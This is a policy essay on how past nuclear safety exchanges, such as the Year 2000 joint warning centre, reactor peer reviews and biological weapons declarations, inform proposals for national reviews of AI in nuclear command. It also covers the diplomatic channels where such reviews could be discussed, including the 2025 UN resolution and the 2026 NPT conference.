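The United States disclosed only the principle of the locks on its nuclear weapons, which would not help anyone open one, and kept the circuits secret. The Soviet Union later built similar blocking devices. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disobedient commander, so it is hard to tell whether the American disclosure prompted this work, sped it up or made no difference. But the disclosure required no agreement or reply, and the United States would have lost almost nothing if Moscow had ignored it.

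The first formal promise came in 1971, as a by-product of talks on limiting strategic weapons. In the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". Each side also had to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It had to do the same if missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war.

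The first of these undertakings is very close to the proposal for national reviews. A review would be a natural way to fulfil it, but neither government had to hold one or tell the other what it had improved. The duty to report incidents was stricter as written but weak in practice, because each government could decide for itself whether an embarrassing event had created a risk of war. After newspapers reported the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain of a "tremendous danger". The Soviet government did not tell the United States at the time about its own false alarm in 1983.

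The agreement has no end date, and it has probably lasted because it requires so little. An article in Lawfare proposed it, along with the 1963 hotline, as a model for American and Chinese measures on AI. To be of much use, the agreement's reporting duty would need clearer triggers, such as any false alarm that led either side to raise its forces' alert level.

### Warhead scientists and security fences

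In December 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories, who had been visiting one another since 1992, compared work on fires and crashes, protecting storage sites and detecting tampering. They shared only unclassified information and left out warhead designs. The agreement lapsed in the 2000s, and contact between the laboratories dwindled as relations worsened. Little public evidence shows which Russian safeguards changed as a result.

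The results of American aid are easier to see. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Congress began in 1991, the Pentagon gave Russia strong containers and secure railcars for moving warheads, and fences and sensors for the sites where they were stored. Susan Koch, the Pentagon official responsible for the programme's policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the work on storage had grown from 50 locations to 123 (Koch 2000, *Statement of Dr. Susan Koch*). She was asking for another $458 million, so she had reason to present the programme favourably, but she also acknowledged that access to sensitive Russian sites was one of its biggest problems. The Pentagon could deliver security equipment to the warhead sites, but it could help install it only if the Russian defence ministry let Americans in.

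When NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999, Russia suspended most defence cooperation with the United States. Koch reported that threat reduction "continued unabated", and that the two governments extended the legal agreement behind it by seven years during the bombing. Russia badly needed the money and equipment it was receiving, because by her estimate its defence spending had fallen by at least 80 percent since 1991. The two governments had also already agreed who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents.

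### The year-2000 fault

The most useful precedent for AI began with the programming shortcut of storing years as two digits, which meant that at midnight on 31 December 1999 many computers might take "00" to mean 1900. American and Russian engineers had both used the shortcut, so the two countries' warning systems could fail on the same night for the same reason. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999) reported that the Pentagon was worried about false alarms but saw no danger of missiles launching themselves.

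The United States first had to convince others that the Year 2000 computer problem existed. Nextgov's *United States, Russia cooperate on Year 2000 nuclear risk* (1998) quotes Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre as saying in June 1998 that Russia and China had only a "rudimentary understanding" of what the problem could do to nuclear command. By then, Strategic Command had held technical discussions with its Russian counterpart.

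Each country then reviewed its own systems. Strategic Command's war-planning network alone contained about 5,000 pieces of equipment and software, according to Route Fifty's *Nuclear systems could crash in 2000, study says* (1998). Engineers across the Pentagon repaired more than 2,300 critical systems, and the department spent about $3.6 billion.

In March 1999 General Vladimir Dvorkin, who led a Russian defence ministry research institute, disclosed the scale of Russia's review and named the system most at risk, without describing any particular weakness in it. He told reporters that most computers in Russia's nuclear control systems did not use calendar dates, but that the missile warning system could have problems. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reported him as saying that about 30 working groups were dealing with the fault and had checked 134 facilities.

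The Russian review was less thorough than this suggested. Nextgov's *Russians ask for Y2K help with nukes* (1999) describes a message from the American embassy in Moscow about talks that August, which said the Russian defence ministry had run out of time to examine its code line by line and had decided to go straight to live tests of the 100 systems it considered critical. The ministry asked for help from American software companies, and for computers, generators and emergency vehicles for its warhead storage sites. One Pentagon official thought the list mixed needs with wishes. Another said it was hard to judge the Russian problem "because they don't tell us everything". Washington eventually provided more than ten million dollars, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

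The United States also proposed that officers from both countries watch for missile launches together over the New Year. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US and Russia Cooperate on 'Millenium Bug' Nuclear Threat* (1999) reports that discussions began in Moscow in February 1999, but Russia withdrew from all joint work on the millennium bug on 26 March because of the bombing of Serbia. Talks restarted in August, and the two defence ministers signed a statement in September. An American official regretted the loss of "months of valuable discussions". The fixed New Year deadline may have helped bring the two sides back together.

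The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened at an Air Force base in Colorado, at a cost that press reports put at between $4.5 million and $8 million. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes shifts of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators. NORAD supplied the information. If a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres took off anywhere, the screens would show seven facts:

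- the time of launch
- the starting point
- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

The Russians could then telephone Moscow on a secure line. If a Russian screen showed an attack that American sensors had not detected, commanders in Moscow would have had a reason to wait.

Both sides protected their secrets. The Americans showed processed results, which revealed less about their satellites than raw signals would have. The Russians supplied no electronic data, although they could share information by telephone. Some analysts thought Moscow did not want Americans to learn how badly its warning system had decayed. The arrangement therefore required little of Russia, but it gave the Americans no independent source to check their own screens against.

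Nothing happened that the centre needed to resolve. The crews detected three short-range Russian missiles fired at Chechnya, but these were below the agreed threshold. The Pentagon's worst Y2K failure was in a different system, a ground station that could not process information from intelligence satellites for two to three hours (Garamone, 2000, *Y2K has Little Effect on DoD, Hamre Says*). Even an expensive review with a precise list of faults to look for had missed something important, in the kind of supporting intelligence system that reviewers of AI could easily leave out.

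The quiet night is weak evidence that the effort was necessary. The repairs may have prevented serious failures, or officials may have exaggerated the danger. Russia came through safely after skipping its line-by-line check, so either its live tests found the faults that mattered or there were few to find. The centre never had to settle a false alarm. The most certain benefits came from the national reviews and from warning other countries early, since engineers found and repaired faults.

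The two countries later used the experience differently. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recorded its testing methods and lessons, and within a year had applied them to command systems in Korea and at Joint Forces Command. American officers in Colorado had also expected to transfer their procedures directly to a permanent joint centre in Moscow.

### The centre that never opened

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data permanently, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the detailed agreement in June 2000. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) describes a $7 million project in a renovated schoolhouse, due for completion by June 2001. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who supported the idea, said American and Russian sensors together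 would perform 20 to 70 percent better than either country's alone. Russian radars had a good view of the Middle East, for example, and the United States had better satellites.

Under The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each side would report much the same facts as in Colorado, without saying which sensor had supplied them, and neither could pass the information to anyone else without permission. Sharing would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets, then expand in two further phases to shorter-range missiles and to launches by other states. A joint commission would decide when to start each new phase.

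But the negotiators postponed two legal questions, taxes on equipment and liability for damage, and agreed that construction could not begin until they had settled liability. Eight years later they were still discussing it. A leaked cable, the U.S. Department of State's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records American lawyers giving examples of what might go wrong, such as a drunken visitor destroying the computers. The Russians were willing to give up claims against the American government but wanted its contractors to buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. Their chief negotiator said his ministry could not justify corporate immunity to the Russian parliament.

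*Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) attributes the delay in opening the centre first to tax and liability issues and then to Russian objections to American plans for missile defence. In June 2010, less than three weeks after the agreement's original ten-year term ran out, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to continue working on shared warning data, but the centre never opened.

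The legal dispute was probably more a sign of the project's low priority than the cause of its failure. Threat reduction raised the same legal questions, with more dangerous work and far more money involved, yet the two governments renewed its protections during the Kosovo war. The Colorado centre avoided most of the difficulty because it was temporary and the Americans supplied the building and the data. Still, each year spent on contractors' insurance was another year in which the project could get caught up in an unrelated dispute.

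A more routine form of exchange lasted much longer. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe the offices that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under a 1987 agreement to pass on notices required by treaties. The American senators who first proposed the centres also wanted them to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises, but the two governments agreed on a narrower role. The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. They stayed in contact after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, with staff testing the line every two hours.

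Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that little public evidence shows whether the centres have prevented an accidental war, but they give one good example of the centres' use. When American forces went on high alert on 11 September 2001, an official used the channel to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar operators took a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible missile attack. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the warning crews. A lesson about AI could be lost in the same way if it reached diplomats but not engineers.

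### India and Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began helping Pakistan to secure its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detection equipment and training for Pakistani staff. American officials also debated whether to offer the technology behind their coded locks, but withheld it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officers suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. Pakistan developed its own code system.

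Pakistan protected its secrets by keeping Americans away from the weapons and their locations, so American officials could not fully check how it used the equipment, and outsiders cannot measure how much safer the arsenal became. Pakistan would probably be as suspicious of AI safety software as it was of the locks, because a backdoor is easier to hide in an AI model than in physical equipment such as fencing. It would more readily accept a description of a test that its own engineers could build.

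On 21 February 2007 in New Delhi, India and Pakistan signed their own agreement on nuclear weapons accidents. It closely resembles the American-Soviet agreement of 1971. Each state agreed to improve its safeguards as it saw fit and to notify the other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that might spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement came out of a peace process that had begun three years earlier, and the two governments went ahead with the signing only days after bombs on a train between their countries killed 68 people. They renewed the agreement for five years in 2012 and again in 2017.

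The limits of the arrangement became clear on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, but India did not admit that the missile was its own until 11 March. The 2007 agreement did not clearly apply, because the missile was not nuclear. An earlier agreement requires advance notice of missile tests, but it covers only ballistic missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of an accidental launch.

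India shared very little of what it learned about the launch. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then said that officers had not followed standard procedures, and dismissed three of them. It refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. More detail emerged when one of the dismissed officers went to court in Delhi, where, according to Indian press reports, the air force said that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached. Pakistan could have used that information early on to judge whether the launch was deliberate and to check its own missiles for a similar weakness.

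Many accidents involving AI would fall into the same gap. A duty to report nuclear weapons accidents would not cover a conventional drone guided by AI that crossed a border by mistake, even if the neighbouring state thought it was the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A better rule would require a report whenever the neighbour might reasonably mistake the event for an attack.

### Reactor operators and biological declarations

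Companies that run nuclear power plants share safety lessons far more thoroughly than armed forces do. American operators created a joint institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from around the world, including Soviet ones, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Teams of engineers from other companies spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch its staff at work, and report their criticisms confidentially to its managers. Operators also send one another reports of faults and near misses.

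Confidentiality encourages managers to be frank, but reviewers also need a way to make them act. In the United States, the joint institute's ratings affect what a company pays for insurance, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. The institute, which had repeatedly criticised the plant, then pressed the company's board until senior executives left. Nuclear companies had a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

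Peer reviewers can still miss dangers they do not usually ask about. Before 2011, the international association's reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid less attention to whether its design could withstand an extreme event. After a tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster that year, the association added emergency preparation and some aspects of design to its reviews and carried them out more often.

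The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, set up a similar arrangement for civil nuclear plants. Roughly every three years, each party reports on the safety of its plants. Other governments send written questions about the report and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. There is no penalty for a poor report. Nearly 100 states have joined, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, so officials in seven nuclear-armed states already know how to describe their safety measures to foreigners and answer awkward questions about them. However, the convention doesn't cover military systems, and answering similar questions about a warning centre might reveal a target.

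The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention come closer to military secrets. Governments agreed on them in 1986 and began submitting them the next year. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, any past offensive programmes. Participation has grown slowly, from about 40 states a year in the mid-1990s to about 70 around 2010 and roughly 100 by 2023, a little over half of the parties. Many governments now publish their declarations, while others share them only with other parties.

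The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme when it submitted its early declarations, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that an offensive programme had existed. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper from the United Nations disarmament research institute, lists deception and selective implementation among the common problems of confidence-building measures. The biological declarations suffer from both. They can help an honest government show that a suspicious-looking laboratory is harmless, but nobody checks them, and about half of the parties submit nothing in a typical year.

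### Whether trust came first

The table compares relations when each exchange began with what happened to it later.

| Exchange | Relations at the start | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Speech on coded locks, 1962 | Very tense | Needed no further cooperation |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Improving | Survived later crises, with poor reporting |
| Warhead safety exchange, 1994 | Good | Faded as relations worsened |
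| Year-2000 centre, 1999 | Strained | Stopped over Kosovo, resumed and finished |
| Data exchange centre, 2000 | Mixed | Never opened |
| American aid to Pakistan, from 2001 | Newly close | Continued despite Pakistani suspicion |
| India-Pakistan accidents agreement, 2007 | Improving | Renewed, but did not cover the 2022 accident |
| Reactor operators' reviews, 1989 | Improving | Became routine |
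| Biological declarations, 1987 | Improving | Grew slowly despite Soviet deception |

Most exchanges began when relations were already improving, so sharing usually followed some political trust. Cases in which sharing created trust that then changed the wider relationship are harder to find. American and Russian officers worked well together in Colorado, but this did not save the permanent centre. Scientists and officials who met for years came to trust one another, and Koch thought that threat reduction had produced "rich dividends" of this kind. But this trust was mostly between the people involved, and it did little to settle arguments about Kosovo or missile defence.

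However, these exchanges did not strictly require trust. The United States disclosed the idea of coded locks just after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, and Russia returned to the year-2000 talks while still angry about Serbia. Each expected to be safer if the other side used the information it shared. These examples support the proposal for AI reviews, but only tentatively, because exchanges that collapsed before anyone announced them have left little trace.

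### What would carry over to AI

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is digital, changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies, which affects what states can share. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. They add that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI model is safe.

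The year-2000 fault was also digital and mostly in commercial technology, but it was much simpler than the faults in AI. Everyone knew its cause and its date, and engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward. A rival gained little by keeping quiet about it. Many weaknesses in AI have no agreed test, and an attacker could exploit some of them. The closest AI equivalent would be a fault in a freely available model or software library that several armed forces had adopted. A state that found such a fault could warn the others, as the United States did in 1998, if a repair existed and the fault was more likely to cause a false alarm than to help an attacker.

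AI models change quickly, which is a reason not to copy the schedules of the older exchanges. An annual declaration would describe models that a state had already replaced, and a three-year cycle would be worse. States could keep an annual report for things that change slowly, such as who reviews the systems and how, and send a short notice whenever they discover a serious fault. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show that rivals can exchange frequent, narrow messages for decades. States should also agree in advance on who receives a notice, since Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch was lost within the Russian government.

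Companies make some kinds of sharing easier. A supplier that learns of a fault from one customer can warn all its customers without saying who found it, much as reactor operators circulate reports of near misses. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the report of a workshop that OpenAI hosted, considers measures that include sharing reports of incidents and testing models together. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write it, so AI companies have at least discussed such ideas.

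The reactor operators cooperate under conditions that AI suppliers mostly lack. They rarely compete for the same customers, their insurers reward good ratings, and the public tends to blame the whole industry for one company's accident. AI companies compete fiercely and may fear that reporting a fault will lose them a contract. The military customers of American and Chinese companies are also rivals, so a fault report that passed easily among American suppliers might never reach the engineers who maintain a Chinese warning system unless governments passed it on themselves.

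## Where reviews and lessons could be discussed

How much a government can share from a review depends partly on the audience it chooses. Campaigners for fail-safe reviews have approached most of the possible audiences since 2020, and have found it much easier to persuade retired officials and states without nuclear weapons than the governments that would have to hold the reviews.

### The campaign since 2020

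In March 2020 Sam Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state examine its own safeguards. Berghofer lists four organisations that have promoted the idea since then: NTI, the European Leadership Network, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group. The last is an unofficial group of former ministers, retired officers and experts that includes both Russians and Americans. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its leaders jointly urged all nuclear-armed states to hold reviews. The workshops with individual countries began in October 2024.

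In February 2026, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group asked for less in a new statement signed by 75 senior figures. The group called on nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, a process that "could include" internal fail-safe reviews. The softer wording may reflect the workshops, where French and British officials had turned down an American-style review. France or Britain could accept the new request without adopting a foreign procedure, but a government could also claim to have met it after doing very little.

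The signatories also wanted the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures at the NPT review conference that opened in April 2026. They hoped that stronger national safeguards would lead to new talks on arms control and confidence-building.

The campaign's clearest success with a government is still the second American review, which Congress ordered at the end of 2021. Chinese officials have met the campaigners, Pakistani officials have attended a workshop, and a British minister has answered a question in the House of Lords. No nuclear-armed state apart from the United States has announced a review. Nunn's standing in Congress helped the campaign in Washington, but the campaign has had no comparable access to the other eight governments.

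### Comparing the channels

The table compares the places where officials or experts could discuss reviews. The third column is a judgement about what a cautious government might be willing to say in each.

| Channel | Who attends | What a state could say there | Public record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | Officials of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states | Definitions, general principles, which bodies review safeguards | A 2022 statement that nuclear war must never be fought |
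| US-China talks | Leaders and officials | How people check AI-generated assessments; warnings of incidents | One sentence on human control in 2024 |
| US-Russia contacts | Officials and the staff of the risk reduction centres | Urgent notices about faults or false alarms | A working message line, but no known AI agenda |
| NATO briefings | Allied governments and legislators | Classified accounts of a review's method | A proposal by Berghofer |
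| NPT meetings | Most states, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea | A review's mandate and general lessons | A recommendation in 2025; no agreed outcome in 2026 |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members | National policy | A 2025 resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported |
| Meetings on military AI | Governments, companies and researchers | Testing standards and lessons from conventional systems | A 2024 blueprint and a UN exchange in 2026 |
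| Unofficial dialogues | Experts, former officials and some serving ones | Almost anything unclassified, without attribution | Workshops with five countries since 2024 |

The P5 process is the only regular channel that brings Russian and Chinese officials together with the three Western nuclear powers. Britain took over as chair in September 2025. Berghofer suggested starting with terminology and moving on to the principles behind each state's safeguards, such as how it keeps new technology from interfering with NC3. The European Leadership Network would add discussion of how to communicate about incidents and how warning systems should treat AI-generated assessments. Berghofer calls the plan highly ambitious. Even if it worked, it would leave out India and Pakistan, whose leaders may have less than a minute to judge a warning.

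A narrower but more promising subject for Washington and Beijing is how to put the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi into practice. The European Leadership Network proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Each government could explain how it meets those conditions without describing a particular sensor or model. For example, it could disclose that officers see a label on every AI-generated report and may ask for the original data.

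Regular talks of this kind do not seem to have begun. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association wrote that nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. The most recent substantial American-Chinese exchange on fail-safe reviews was the unofficial workshop in October 2025. American and Russian officials have a better technical channel in their risk reduction centres, but there is no known agreement to use it for AI.

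NATO would be a more comfortable setting for the three Western nuclear powers (the P3). Berghofer points out that allies have legitimate questions about French and British safeguards as Europe relies more on nuclear deterrence, and that in a closed briefing the P3 would not face criticism from adversaries. The P3 could therefore describe a review's method in some detail. But a briefing that Russian and Chinese officials cannot attend will not reassure them. It might be most useful as a rehearsal, in which officials learn which details they can safely release more widely.

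Meetings on military AI have a different gap, because they cover the whole field and nuclear weapons are a small part of the agenda. But they do cover the conventional intelligence and targeting tools that a nuclear review could easily miss. Governments have held summits on the responsible military use of AI since 2023. Pakistan and the P3 endorsed the 2024 blueprint from the Seoul summit, but China did not.

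The United Nations held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange among member states and non-governmental organisations. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to write a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, so the discussion at least gives diplomats a written record. The United States had voted against holding the meeting, after supporting a similar resolution the year before. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology.

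Unofficial dialogues have produced most of the detailed discussion of reviews. Participants can admit problems because nobody will quote them by name, and a government can disown an idea that goes badly. But because governments can disown what is said, participants cannot commit them to anything. A retired Chinese officer may explain convincingly why a review would help China, but the explanation will not change American planners' estimate of Chinese warning systems.

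### The 2026 NPT conference

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Review conferences make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block the final document.

Support for fail-safe reviews entered this process mainly through the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 non-nuclear states that looks for practical steps towards disarmament. In a 2025 working paper on emerging technologies, the group recommended that nuclear-weapon states regularly review their fail-safe mechanisms. Berghofer quotes its view that conversations about national safety measures, including with non-nuclear states, "would be a welcome risk reduction measure". The group includes American allies such as Germany and Japan as well as Indonesia and Ethiopia, so the recommendation came from more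 than one political camp.

Berghofer wanted the nuclear powers to respond with papers. France could describe *contrôle gouvernemental*, including the gendarmerie's role and how the government updates the rules. Britain, which has published almost nothing about its assessment group, could explain the group's work. The two could also write a joint paper, but she thought one from all three Western powers was unlikely in the political climate of 2025. There was some reason to expect a good reception. At a preparatory meeting that year, Britain and France were the only P5 members to open their draft national reports to discussion, and both friendly and critical states welcomed this.

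The 2026 conference ended without an agreed outcome, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Even a mild recommendation on fail-safe reviews therefore could not gain the formal support of all the treaty's members.

Governments can still disclose their reviews despite the failure, because they need nobody's consent to submit a working paper. The P3 made their promise on human control in a working paper for the 2022 conference. That conference also failed, yet diplomats and researchers still cite the promise. France or Britain could publish an account of its AI safeguards in the same way at the next preparatory meeting.

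### The General Assembly votes

Mexico led the first attempt at the UN General Assembly to address AI in nuclear command directly. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and introduced a draft resolution in October. According to the debate transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process.

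The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes three requests that bear on national reviews. It calls for human control and oversight of NC3 systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into effect and to voluntarily inform relevant forums about them, "without prejudice to national security". It also calls for confidence-building measures. The second request comes close to asking states to disclose a review, although the resolution does not mention reviews. None of the requests is legally binding.

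The disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 December 2025 the full assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states voted against it.

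The table gives the reasons of the seven nuclear-armed states whose positions are known. It draws on the debate transcripts and an account from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| State | Vote | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The subject was premature, lacked agreed definitions, and belonged first among nuclear-armed states |
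| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other NPT nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | The subject needed more study, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in what states disclose about their systems |

None of these governments argued that a machine should decide on nuclear use. India's delegate told the committee that humans would make such decisions and that AI could improve NC3 (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). India repeated the first point in Geneva three months later. The disagreement was mainly about whether the assembly was the right place for the subject and whether the text treated the technology fairly.

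The Western complaint about balance has some merit. The resolution welcomes AI that could help to verify disarmament, but does not mention that AI might filter out false alarms. Australia and Switzerland, which both voted in favour, also wanted more on the benefits, and Japan abstained for much the same reason. The P3's rejection is still odd, because the text cites their own promises approvingly. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

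Russia's objection is easier to test. If the subject should be discussed first among nuclear-armed states, a P5 member could propose it in the P5. Russia would then have to join the discussion or find another reason to refuse. The P5 could also address Russia's complaint about definitions.

China's position leaves a little more room for national reviews. In the same debate, on a different resolution, its delegate opposed uniform standards of nuclear transparency and argued that states should take transparency measures voluntarily, according to their own conditions. A national review with voluntary disclosure fits that position well, though a government could also use the argument to justify disclosing nothing.

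Mexico's experience suggests that weakening a text may not win over the nuclear powers. Egypt supported the resolution but regretted that it had lost much of its original ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway. Switzerland thought the follow-up was still too vague. The assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. RSIS regards this as the start of a lasting discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, is more cautious and describes the resolution as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

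### A word that does not translate

Diplomats who discuss fail-safe reviews may mean different things by "fail-safe". Berghofer writes that the term has no easy equivalent in Chinese or Russian. Even in English, people often use it to mean something that cannot fail, whereas engineers mean something that does no harm when it fails.

The difference could cause a serious misunderstanding in translation. A common Russian engineering term, *otkazoustoichivost*, means fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working after a part breaks. A fault-tolerant launch system can still launch after losing a communication link, while a fail-safe one may block a launch because the link is lost. A Russian official who heard "fail-safe" as "fault-tolerant" could think that Washington was inviting Moscow to make its retaliation more reliable, which American planners call the "always" requirement, rather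 than to prevent accidental or unauthorized use, which they call "never".

French officials understand the English term "fail-safe" but avoid it. They regard *contrôle gouvernemental* as a French system, with its own legal basis, that does not transfer to other countries. If campaigners insist on "fail-safe", they may alienate a government that already does much of what they want. Berghofer proposes a P5 glossary that would explain how each state understands the term and suggest how best to translate it. The five governments have some practice at this, since a working group led by China produced a P5 glossary of nuclear terms in 2015.

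A glossary for AI reviews would need to define more terms. "Human control" could cover only the final order or also the information behind it. "AI" could include all automation or only software that learns from data, and a state that chose the narrower meaning might leave older warning software out of its review. "Review" could mean a routine inspection by the operators or a fresh examination by outsiders. Without a shared definition, a French report of a "review" might lead American readers to assume that outside experts had seen the whole system.

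Russia and India both cited the lack of common concepts when they declined to support the UN resolution, so work on terms would respond to an objection they have raised. Governments could also use that work to delay talks on substance. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A glossary that records different meanings side by side avoids part of this problem, because no government has to give up its preferred definition before talks on substance start.

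### The Rome Declaration and a treaty

Some supporters of reviews also want binding rules. On 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration at a meeting convened around an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. The European Leadership Network reports that the meeting had more than 200 participants and that the declaration calls for a treaty to ban the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons. The participants also called for fail-safe reviews to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI.

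The negotiators would find it hardest to decide which uses of AI were "reckless," and perhaps how much testing would make a use acceptable. States that had already reviewed their systems would know more about which rules they could follow. If several of them had published their principles, the negotiators could start by looking for common ground in those.

The European Leadership Network argues that confidence-building can go ahead while slow treaty talks continue, and can establish the practices a treaty would rest on. It suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and a procedure for communicating about AI incidents. Its model is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises.

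The history of European security supports this argument. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, governments agreed to give voluntary notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold and accepted inspections, and in 1990 they signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in Europe. By then officers on both sides had some experience of watching each other's forces. But Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy probably mattered more than the earlier notices, and nobody can count on a similar change now.

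The opposite worry is that voluntary steps will replace a treaty. A government could announce a review, take the diplomatic credit and argue that binding rules were unnecessary. In the 2025 debate, India's delegate made a related point about national moratoria on producing material for nuclear weapons, calling them "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable" and wanting a treaty instead. Britain, France, Russia and the United States declared such moratoria in the 1990s. There is still no treaty, mainly because Pakistan has blocked negotiations for years, fearing that a ban would lock in India's larger stock of material.

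At present, there is little treaty-making on AI in nuclear command for voluntary exchange to displace. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a non-binding resolution, so a binding treaty is a distant prospect. The risk that voluntary exchange would replace a treaty would grow if serious treaty talks began. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Experts could start the technical work before their governments had decided whether they wanted a treaty.

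### The disarmament objection

Many states without nuclear weapons have a more basic fear, that the nuclear powers will offer safer arsenals in place of smaller ones. The NPT obliges its five nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament but does not mention fail-safe reviews. A government that reported on its careful management of AI could appear responsible while it expanded its arsenal or built new weapons.

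Several delegates raised this fear even as they voted for Mexico's resolution. Zimbabwe's delegate said his country supported human control, but "not as a license for any use" of nuclear weapons. Iran's delegate said that risk reduction could not replace genuine disarmament. The resolution includes a similar sentence and refers repeatedly to the period before states eliminate nuclear weapons. That wording allowed governments that reject nuclear deterrence to support a practical measure.

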